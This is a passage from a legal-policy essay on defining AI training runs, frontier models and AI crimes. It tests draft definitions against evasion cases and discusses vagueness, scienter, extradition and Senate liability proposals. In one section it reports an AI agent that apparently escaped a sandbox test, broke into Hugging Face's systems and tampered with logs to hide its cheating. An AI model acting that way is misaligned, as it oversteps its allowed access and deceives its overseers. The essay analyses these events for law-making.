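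| 8. It trains the model on rented computers abroad | Doubtful | US courts presume that a statute applies only at home unless Congress clearly provides otherwise |
| 9. It describes the project as scientific research | Covered | The draft has no exemption for research |
| 10. It finds a method that gives the same capability for 2 × 10²⁵ operations | Not covered | The total is below the threshold |
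| 11. A weather service trains a forecasting model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations | Covered | The draft applies to every AI model |
| 12. A hospital uses 10²¹ operations to fine-tune a model that took another company 3 × 10²⁶ | Not covered | The hospital's own total is small |
| 13. A bank uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations a year to answer customers with a finished model | Not covered | Answering questions is neither pretraining nor fine-tuning |
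| 14. A company trains 30 unrelated models with 5 × 10²⁴ operations each | Not covered | No single model passes the threshold |
| 15. A developer plans 9 × 10²⁵ operations, but hardware faults force it to repeat work and the total reaches 1.05 × 10²⁶ | Covered | Only the final total matters, so the developer has already missed its deadline |

The draft gets eleven cases wrong. It is right only about the research label, the hospital, the bank and the 30 small models. The second draft describes the function instead of naming techniques:

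"Covered training run" means all computation, whatever anyone calls it, that sets or changes the weights of an AI model or produces material for that purpose, if it takes more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. It does not matter who does the work or where. The count includes the operations used to train any weights that the model starts from or is merged from. The definition excludes computation for a model that can only forecast physical measurements.

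The exclusion is narrow on purpose. If the draft instead covered only "general-purpose" models, Juniper could claim that a model for writing software was specialised.

This version covers the first nine evasions and leaves out the weather service. But it gets the hospital wrong, although the first draft had got it right. The hospital's model starts from weights that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, so a few hours of fine-tuning becomes a covered training run. The drafter must therefore run every case again after each change, including those that caused no trouble before. The developer with faulty hardware is also still in breach. The third draft corrects both mistakes:

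A person carries out a covered training run if the person plans, or should expect, to use more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations to set or change the weights of an AI model or to produce material for that purpose. This applies whatever anyone calls the work and wherever it happens. The count includes (a) work by the person's affiliates and by anyone working for or with the person, and (b) the person's own training of any weights that the model starts from or is merged from. This definition excludes a model that can only forecast physical measurements.

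The hospital now counts only its own work. The developer with faulty hardware is covered once it should expect to pass the threshold, so the law must also require it to notify the regulator at that point. Because the test is what a developer "should expect", Juniper cannot avoid coverage by never making a forecast.

Only the tenth case is still wrong, and no count of operations can correct it. The legislature would have to add a capability test or a power to designate particular models.

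A draft revised against the same fifteen cases may fit those cases and little else, so somebody who hasn't seen the revisions should write new cases. For example, Juniper could buy a half-trained model from an unrelated company that had used 6 × 10²⁵ operations, then finish it with another 6 × 10²⁵. The third draft doesn't cover this because neither company used more than 10²⁶ operations, but the longer model clause on training runs does, through its one-third test. A new innocent case could involve a cloud company that only rents computers to Juniper. That company is arguably "working with" Juniper and might have to file its own report, so the next draft should exclude anyone who only supplies computing.

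## What criminal offences require and where AI terms fall short

The third draft in the fifteen-case test depends on what a developer "should expect". That wording suits a duty to notify a regulator, but courts would examine it more strictly if a breach could lead to prison. People must be able to tell in advance what a criminal law forbids, judges resolve remaining doubts in favour of the accused, and prosecutors must normally prove a guilty state of mind for serious crimes.

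### Vagueness

In the United States, a criminal law is void for vagueness if ordinary people can't understand what it prohibits, or if it sets so few limits that police and prosecutors can enforce it arbitrarily. A law against "unsafe" training runs would have both faults. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required anyone loitering or wandering to give an officer "credible and reliable" identification on request, because each officer could decide what was credible and reliable. Police in San Diego had detained or arrested Edward Lawson under that law about 15 times between 1975 and 1977.

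*Johnson v. United States* (2015) concerned the same gun law as *Taylor*. Besides burglary, that law counted any earlier crime that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges couldn't look at what the defendant had done, so they had to imagine an ordinary case of the crime and estimate its risk. The Court had failed to settle the phrase's meaning in four earlier cases, and in *Johnson* it struck the phrase down. "Burglary" survived because *Taylor* had given it fixed elements. The Court did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to a defendant's real conduct. A crime of creating a catastrophic risk might therefore survive a challenge, although a jury would have no accident records to help it decide how much risk is too much.

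Courts sometimes save a vague offence by narrowing it to its core cases. Federal fraud law covers schemes to deprive people of "the intangible right of honest services", and prosecutors used it against Jeffrey Skilling, a former chief executive of Enron, for misleading investors about the company's finances. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court limited the phrase to bribes and kickbacks, which made up most of the earlier cases. Skilling had taken neither. Three justices would have struck the phrase down rather than narrow it. An AI offence has no comparable body of earlier cases, so a judge who wanted to narrow one would have little to work from.

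### Lenity and legality

Under the rule of lenity, a judge reads a criminal law in the defendant's favour if real doubt remains after considering its text, history and purpose, so the defendant doesn't automatically get the narrowest meaning. In *Taylor*, the Supreme Court refused to use lenity to revive the common-law definition of burglary because that definition fitted the statute's purpose so poorly. The company that called its last training stage "optimisation" would therefore have to show that its reading was plausible.

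Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids convicting people of acts that were not crimes when they did them. The European Court of Human Rights has added that judges must not extend an offence by analogy, and that people must be able to foresee what is criminal, if necessary with a lawyer's help. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), French courts had convicted a supermarket manager of selling medicines without being a pharmacist. His shop sold vitamin C and similar products, and lower courts disagreed about whether these were medicines. The European Court found no breach of Article 7, because a professional retailer could have taken legal advice and learned from the rulings of France's highest court that he ran a real risk of prosecution.

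Large AI developers can afford lawyers too, so they could expect little sympathy over a borderline case. But a developer's lawyer today would have no line of judgments to consult, as Cantoni's would have had, and might have official advice that the activity is allowed, as chip exporters did before the US government reinterpreted its 2023 rule.

### Knowledge as a safeguard

Stephen McFadden sold "bath salts" to a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia, for $15 a gram. He compared them to cocaine but labelled some of them as containing no analogues of various listed drugs. A jury convicted him under the Analogue Act, which depends on the disputed phrase "substantially similar". The judge had told the jurors that, to convict, they had to find that McFadden knowingly sold a substance with effects like those of a controlled drug and meant people to consume it.

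In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), which FindLaw reproduces, the Supreme Court held that this was not enough. Prosecutors also had to prove that McFadden knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. They could do so by showing either that he knew the drug laws covered the product, even if he didn't know what it was, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Act. The Court sent the case back for the appeal court to decide whether the faulty instruction had made any difference.

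McFadden had argued that the law would be too vague unless the Court adopted his stricter test. The Court replied that the text was clear and that, in any case, a knowledge requirement reduces vagueness by narrowing the offence and limiting prosecutors' discretion. This brief reply to an argument about interpretation doesn't guarantee that every similarity test is valid, but it does explain why such a law can be tolerable. A seller who doesn't know that two molecules are alike commits no crime, so uncertainty at the edge of the definition is mostly a risk for people who know what they are selling.

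Requiring proof that a developer acted knowingly doesn't make up for a term with no agreed meaning. If competent experts disagree about whether a run was "unsafe", the developer can't know that it was, though they can know that it used 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

Chief Justice Roberts objected to letting prosecutors rely on features alone. He used the example of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, to show that a person can know what a drug does without knowing whether it is a controlled substance, as only hydrocodone is. An AI engineer could similarly know a run's exact size without knowing that any law limits it. The drafter should choose between the two standards that Just Security describes: "knowingly" normally requires awareness of the facts, while "willfully" can also require awareness that the act is unlawful. "Knowingly" is fair for a company with a legal department.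 "Willfully" may be fairer for a student who fine-tunes a downloaded model, although the prosecution in *Ratzlaf* failed because of that requirement.

### Letting an agency fill in the crime

Daniel and Lyrissa Touby made Euphoria, a drug Congress had never banned, in a home laboratory. Adding a drug to the permanent list took 6 to 12 months, so in 1984 Congress let the Attorney General ban one for a year, extendable by six months, when this was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". The Drug Enforcement Administration used that power to ban Euphoria in 1987. The couple's lawyer complained to the U.S. Supreme Court of an "unchecked power to adopt and then to enforce criminal prohibitions".

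In *Daniel Touby et ux. v. United States*, Justice O'Connor (1991) wrote for a unanimous Court that the Attorney General's power to ban a drug had enough checks. The Attorney General had to consider three listed factors, make specific findings about the drug and publish 30 days' notice. Anyone prosecuted could challenge the ban at trial. The Court also saw no constitutional problem in one official both banning a drug and prosecuting its makers. It left open whether Congress must give more specific guidance for criminal rules than for other rules.

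Congress could probably let an agency change a compute threshold backed by prison sentences, if the statute listed the factors to consider and required notice. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, which require an "imminent catastrophic risk" and written reasons, resemble the power in *Touby*. A power to decide which models are "frontier" without such limits would be riskier. In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), three dissenting justices wanted much tighter limits on delegation, and a fourth was willing to reconsider the Court's approach. A majority kept the existing test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), but that case involved telephone charges rather than crime.

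### Which AI terms have a shared core

The uniform definition of burglary in *Taylor* was based on what most states already agreed on and their courts had applied for years. A drafter can test AI terms the same way, by checking what separate laws have in common and whether courts have applied it.

| Rank | Term | What the texts share | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weight theft | Taking or copying nonpublic weights without permission | Altered and partial copies, and whether harm must follow |
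| 2 | Training run | Computation by the developer that changes the weights, including after pretraining | Synthetic data, merged models and work by partners |
| 3 | Frontier model | A very capable or very large general-purpose model | The number, whether capability matters, and whether the developer can rebut the presumption |
| 4 | Loss of control | A model does something that people did not authorise | Whether harm, an unintended goal or an inability to stop the model is necessary |

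Weight theft comes first because older law already defines the conduct. Courts have spent decades deciding what it means to copy secret information without permission. The AI laws and bills add model weights as the object of the offence, and they describe weights in similar terms.

"Training run" has a smaller core. Elm's pretraining and reinforcement learning would count under both SB 53 and the European Commission's guidelines. A criminal law limited to computation that counts under both would be reasonably clear, but Elm could stay outside it by doing more of its work through synthetic data. No court appears to have convicted anyone in a case that depended on the meaning of the term.

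California, New York and Illinois define "frontier model" in nearly the same way, but the later laws largely followed California's, so this is weak evidence that the three legislatures reached the same view independently. States also borrowed burglary definitions, many of them from the Model Penal Code of 1962, but their courts then tested the wording on real defendants. Outside California, New York and Illinois, definitions of frontier models differ even on whether to measure compute or capability.

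The term "loss of control" has almost no agreed meaning, because the texts disagree about which basic facts define it. If a model edited a log file without permission and was stopped a minute later, the incident would be a loss of control under one reading and a software fault under another.

A legislature can still create a crime without a shared core. A speed limit doesn't depend on any natural boundary between fast and slow, and Congress could likewise ban unlicensed runs above 10²⁶ operations. The prosecutor would then rely entirely on the statute's list of what to count. If that list had a gap, a judge could not fill it from general usage, and another country's law probably wouldn't match.

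### Old crimes and new objects

This caution may seem excessive for theft, one of the oldest crimes. Courts have dealt with new kinds of property before, and the jury that convicted Linwei Ding didn't need a special definition of AI chip designs because trade-secret law covers valuable secrets of every kind.

After a federal court overturned Sergey Aleynikov's conviction for taking Goldman Sachs' trading code, New York prosecuted him under a 1967 law against copying "secret scientific material". The law required a "tangible" copy, and Aleynikov argued that the code he had uploaded to a server in Germany was intangible. In 2018 New York's highest court upheld the state conviction, reasoning that the code had a physical form on the server's drive, so a law written decades before cloud storage covered the upload.

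The argument is right about the act of taking, which a weights offence should describe in ordinary words. But Aleynikov's case took nine years to resolve, and judges disagreed about whether copied code was the kind of thing the offences covered. The same dispute would arise over Ivy's difference file or a compressed model, so the statute still has to carefully define the thing taken.

The argument also does not extend to training. A developer that trains a model on its own computers with lawfully obtained data takes nothing from anyone. Its conduct is lawful until a statute forbids it, so the offence depends entirely on the new definition.

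### Crimes that cross borders

In May 2000 the ILOVEYOU virus spread to computers around the world. Investigators traced it to Onel de Guzman, a former student in Manila, but the Philippines had no law against releasing a virus, so prosecutors dropped the case. The United States couldn't extradite him because extradition normally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, a rule called dual criminality. The Philippines passed a law within weeks but could not apply it to what he had already done.

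Dual criminality requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, even if they name or classify the offence differently. The 2003 extradition treaty between the United States and Britain expressly disregards differences in terminology and category, much as *Taylor* disregards the label on a state's offence. The United States asked Britain to extradite Ian Norris, a businessman, for fixing prices. In 2008 the House of Lords refused on that charge because price-fixing alone was not a crime in Britain at the time of the alleged conduct. Britain later extradited him on charges of obstructing the investigation, and a US jury convicted him of conspiracy to obstruct justice.

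A developer charged with training above a compute limit could likewise escape to a country that has no such limit. If the developer had also lied to investigators, that charge would be much easier to match to an offence there.

Cybercrime treaties reduce these gaps by requiring member states to create similar offences. The Budapest Convention of 2001 covers intentional access to "the whole or any part of a computer system without right". It defines computer data broadly enough to include model weights, although its drafters did not have them in mind. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in October 2025 and needs 40 ratifications to take effect, uses different terms for much the same conduct. Both describe what a person does to data or a system without specifying the technique.

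| Conduct | Closest treaty offence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider breaks into a server and copies weights | Illegal access | A state may also require a breach of security measures or a dishonest intent |
| Hazel, who may use Elm's weights, copies them | Probably none | The data offences cover damage and alteration, not copying by someone with access |
| Somebody secretly alters a rival's weights | Data interference | A state may require serious harm |
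| Larch opens accounts under false names to collect outputs | Possibly illegal access or computer-related forgery | Courts may disagree about false registration details |
| A developer exceeds a compute limit | None | Only a new treaty or matching national laws would cover it |
| An AI system enters a computer on its own | Illegal access, if a person intended it | Nobody may have had that intention |

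Hazel's case is the most awkward, because insiders are the most likely thieves. The main international agreement on intellectual property requires countries to protect trade secrets but does not require them to make stealing those secrets a crime. States could agree on an offence of copying any data without right, but that would criminalise an employee who forwarded an embarrassing email to a journalist. Limiting the offence to nonpublic model weights would avoid most of that harm.

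### When no person broke in

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face was a computer crime with no obvious perpetrator. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) describe about 17,000 actions in under two days, with little or no human direction. They note that no court has decided how the intent requirement in the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

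The Act's recklessness provision applies only when someone intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result. Cohen and colleagues think a prosecutor could argue that switching off safeguards while leaving a route to the internet was reckless, but the prosecutor would still have to prove intentional unauthorised access.

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asks why the agent's attack differs from the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program in 1988 that spread through thousands of computers and crashed many of them. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 although he had not meant to cause damage. The likely difference is that Morris wrote the worm to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI says it meant its test to stay inside a sandbox,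 a sealed environment.

The result therefore depends on what particular people knew. Suppose a developer's agents enter an outside company's computers during a test:

| What the responsible employee knew or intended | Probable result under the Act |
|---|---|
| Told the agents to break in | Guilty, because the agents were a tool |
| Expected a break-in with near certainty and ran the test anyway | Arguable, since the Act requires intent |
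| Saw the break-in and let it continue | Arguable, with a stronger case from that moment |
| Knew there was some risk | Probably not guilty |
| Had no idea | Not guilty |

British law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the main offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to secure unauthorised access. The Act's reckless damage offences don't close this gap, because the accused must still know that their conduct was unauthorised.

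A criminal charge against a company still requires a guilty mind. According to Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, a company's criminal liability in the United States depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees. Some courts, however, have let juries combine what several employees knew. In 1987 an appeals court allowed this against the Bank of New England, which had failed to report cash withdrawals that a customer had divided among several cheques. The approach could help prove what a company knew about a training run if one team knew the pretraining total and another knew the rest. It helps less with proving intent, because combining innocent facts known to different employees doesn't show that any of them intended to break in.

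A prosecutor might try to use the AI system's own state of mind. Chris Painter, who runs the testing organisation METR, told a Senate hearing that the agents had spent days hiding their cheating, including by interfering with logs (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). In a human employee, that would be strong evidence of guilt. But a leading summary of US agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of its user rather than an agent, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The company can't blame the program, but the program's apparent intentions don't become the company's either. If they did, the company would be liable without any human fault, and lawmakers who want that should say so openly.

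### Strict liability and the Senate proposals

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged senators at the same hearing to consider strict liability, which needs no proof of fault, when AI agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Courts accept strict criminal liability mainly for public health and safety rules with light penalties. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the problem. He was fined $250 in total. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), where the offence carried up to ten years in prison, the Court required proof that the defendant knew his rifle could fire automatically.

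Britain has a harsher rule for dog owners, who can go to prison for up to 14 years if their dog is "dangerously out of control" and kills somebody, even if they intended no harm. The law counts a dog as out of control when there are reasonable grounds to fear it will injure someone, which most jurors can judge. But in *R v Robinson-Pierre* (2013), the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a man whose dog attacked police officers in the street after they broke down his door. The court held that the offence requires some act or omission by the owner that contributes to the danger. A developer whose stolen model attacked a hospital could make the same argument.

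Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing on 30 September, proposed both civil and criminal liability that week. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* describes his plan to let prosecutors charge companies that know their agents can commit crimes and fail to create reasonable safeguards. Users who knowingly deployed an agent and let it commit crimes would also be liable. Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026) reports that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps.

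Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the resulting AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. As MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes it, the bill has two weaknesses:

- An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent "that recklessly causes" hacking damage. Recklessness normally means ignoring a risk one is aware of, so a court might have to decide whether software can be reckless. The bill should ask whether the operator was.
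- A developer would be liable for lacking reasonable safeguards if it knew, "or had reason to know", of an agent's hacking capabilities. The September plan, as reported, required actual knowledge. Frontier developers routinely test for these capabilities, so nearly all of them would meet either version, and guilt would depend on what safeguards were "reasonable".

Developers have no settled standard for reasonable safeguards. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document each decision about safeguards, because a written risk analysis can be an effective defence. This advice is sensible, but it could also produce paperwork like the Nimrod safety case.

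Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that participants at an October panel warned against automatically assigning criminal intent to a developer because its agent broke the law. An offence that applied only to companies would be consistent with that warning. A company could be fined if an AI system under its control entered a computer without permission, unless the company proved that it had followed containment rules published in advance. The British offence of failing to prevent bribery works similarly, but it requires a person to have paid a bribe.

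Civil cases may develop faster. In September an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. Liu reports that the group wants a court order against further unauthorised access rather than damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Hawley and Murphy's bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will then control both chambers, but in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

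### A broad duty with narrow crimes

A drafter can avoid asking a jury to apply the least settled terms by using different definitions for different consequences. A broad functional definition determines who must report, test and submit to inspection, with civil fines for breaches. Only people who lie to the regulator, knowingly evade a duty or defy an order face prison. Stealing model weights can be a separate crime, because its core meaning is settled enough for criminal law.

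US law on car emissions already works much like this. Regulators define a "defeat device" broadly, as a design feature that makes emission controls less effective in normal driving. Volkswagen programmed about 590,000 diesel cars to reduce pollution fully only when the software detected an official test. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements, and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine. The broad definition covered the software, but prosecutors could also rely on the company's deliberate lies.

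For AI, the crimes could read:

1. A person must not give the regulator information about an AI model, or about work on one, that the person knows is false and relevant to the regulator's decision.
2. A person must not divide, move or rename work on an AI model in order to prevent a report that the person knows this Act requires.
3. A person who has received an order under this Act must not knowingly disobey it. At trial, the person may argue that the regulator had no power to make the order, unless a court has already decided that question.
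4. A breach of this section is an offence. Nothing in this section narrows the meaning of a term used elsewhere in this Act.

Paragraph 4 is meant to keep lenity from spreading to civil cases. In *Leocal v. Ashcroft* (2004), the Supreme Court explained that a term with both criminal and civil uses has one meaning, so lenity can narrow it in a civil case too. If a crime depended on the full definition of "training run", a court might narrow that definition for every developer's reporting duties. A judge determined to narrow the term may do so despite an instruction in the statute. Keeping the term out of the criminal section is safer, and these paragraphs do that, though paragraph 2 still depends on it indirectly.

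False-statement crimes are also hard to prove when the reporting rules are unclear. In 1999 a jury convicted two hospital executives of lying in cost reports to government health programmes. An appeals court reversed the convictions in *United States v. Whiteside* (2002) because the executives had classified the interest on a loan according to a reasonable reading of unclear rules. A developer that reported "no covered training run" could use the same defence. The regulator should instead ask for the number of operations used in each stage, including generating data, because the developer would know whether that number was true or false.

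Safety advocates could object that these crimes punish dishonesty but not dangerous conduct. A reckless developer that filled in every form truthfully would commit none of them, even if its model killed people before an order arrived. Ordinary homicide law might apply, but proving who caused the deaths would be difficult. This is the approach's most serious weakness. A legislature can reduce it by requiring the regulator's acceptance before the largest runs start, as the clause on unsafe runs does, and by making it a crime to knowingly start such a run without that acceptance. That offence would need a definition of the run, so it should apply only to computation that is plainly part of one, such as pretraining and the developer's own reinforcement learning.

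Developers, by contrast, worry that a crime of disobeying orders gives too much power to whoever issues them. The government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft bill Anthropic was circulating in October would require a judge's approval before the government could block a model. The bill Senate leaders were negotiating in September would instead let a company go to court after the decision, as Stan reports. Requiring approval beforehand protects developers better but takes time, and an agent can do a lot of damage in a day. The law could let an official stop a model for [72 hours] and require a judge to approve anything longer.
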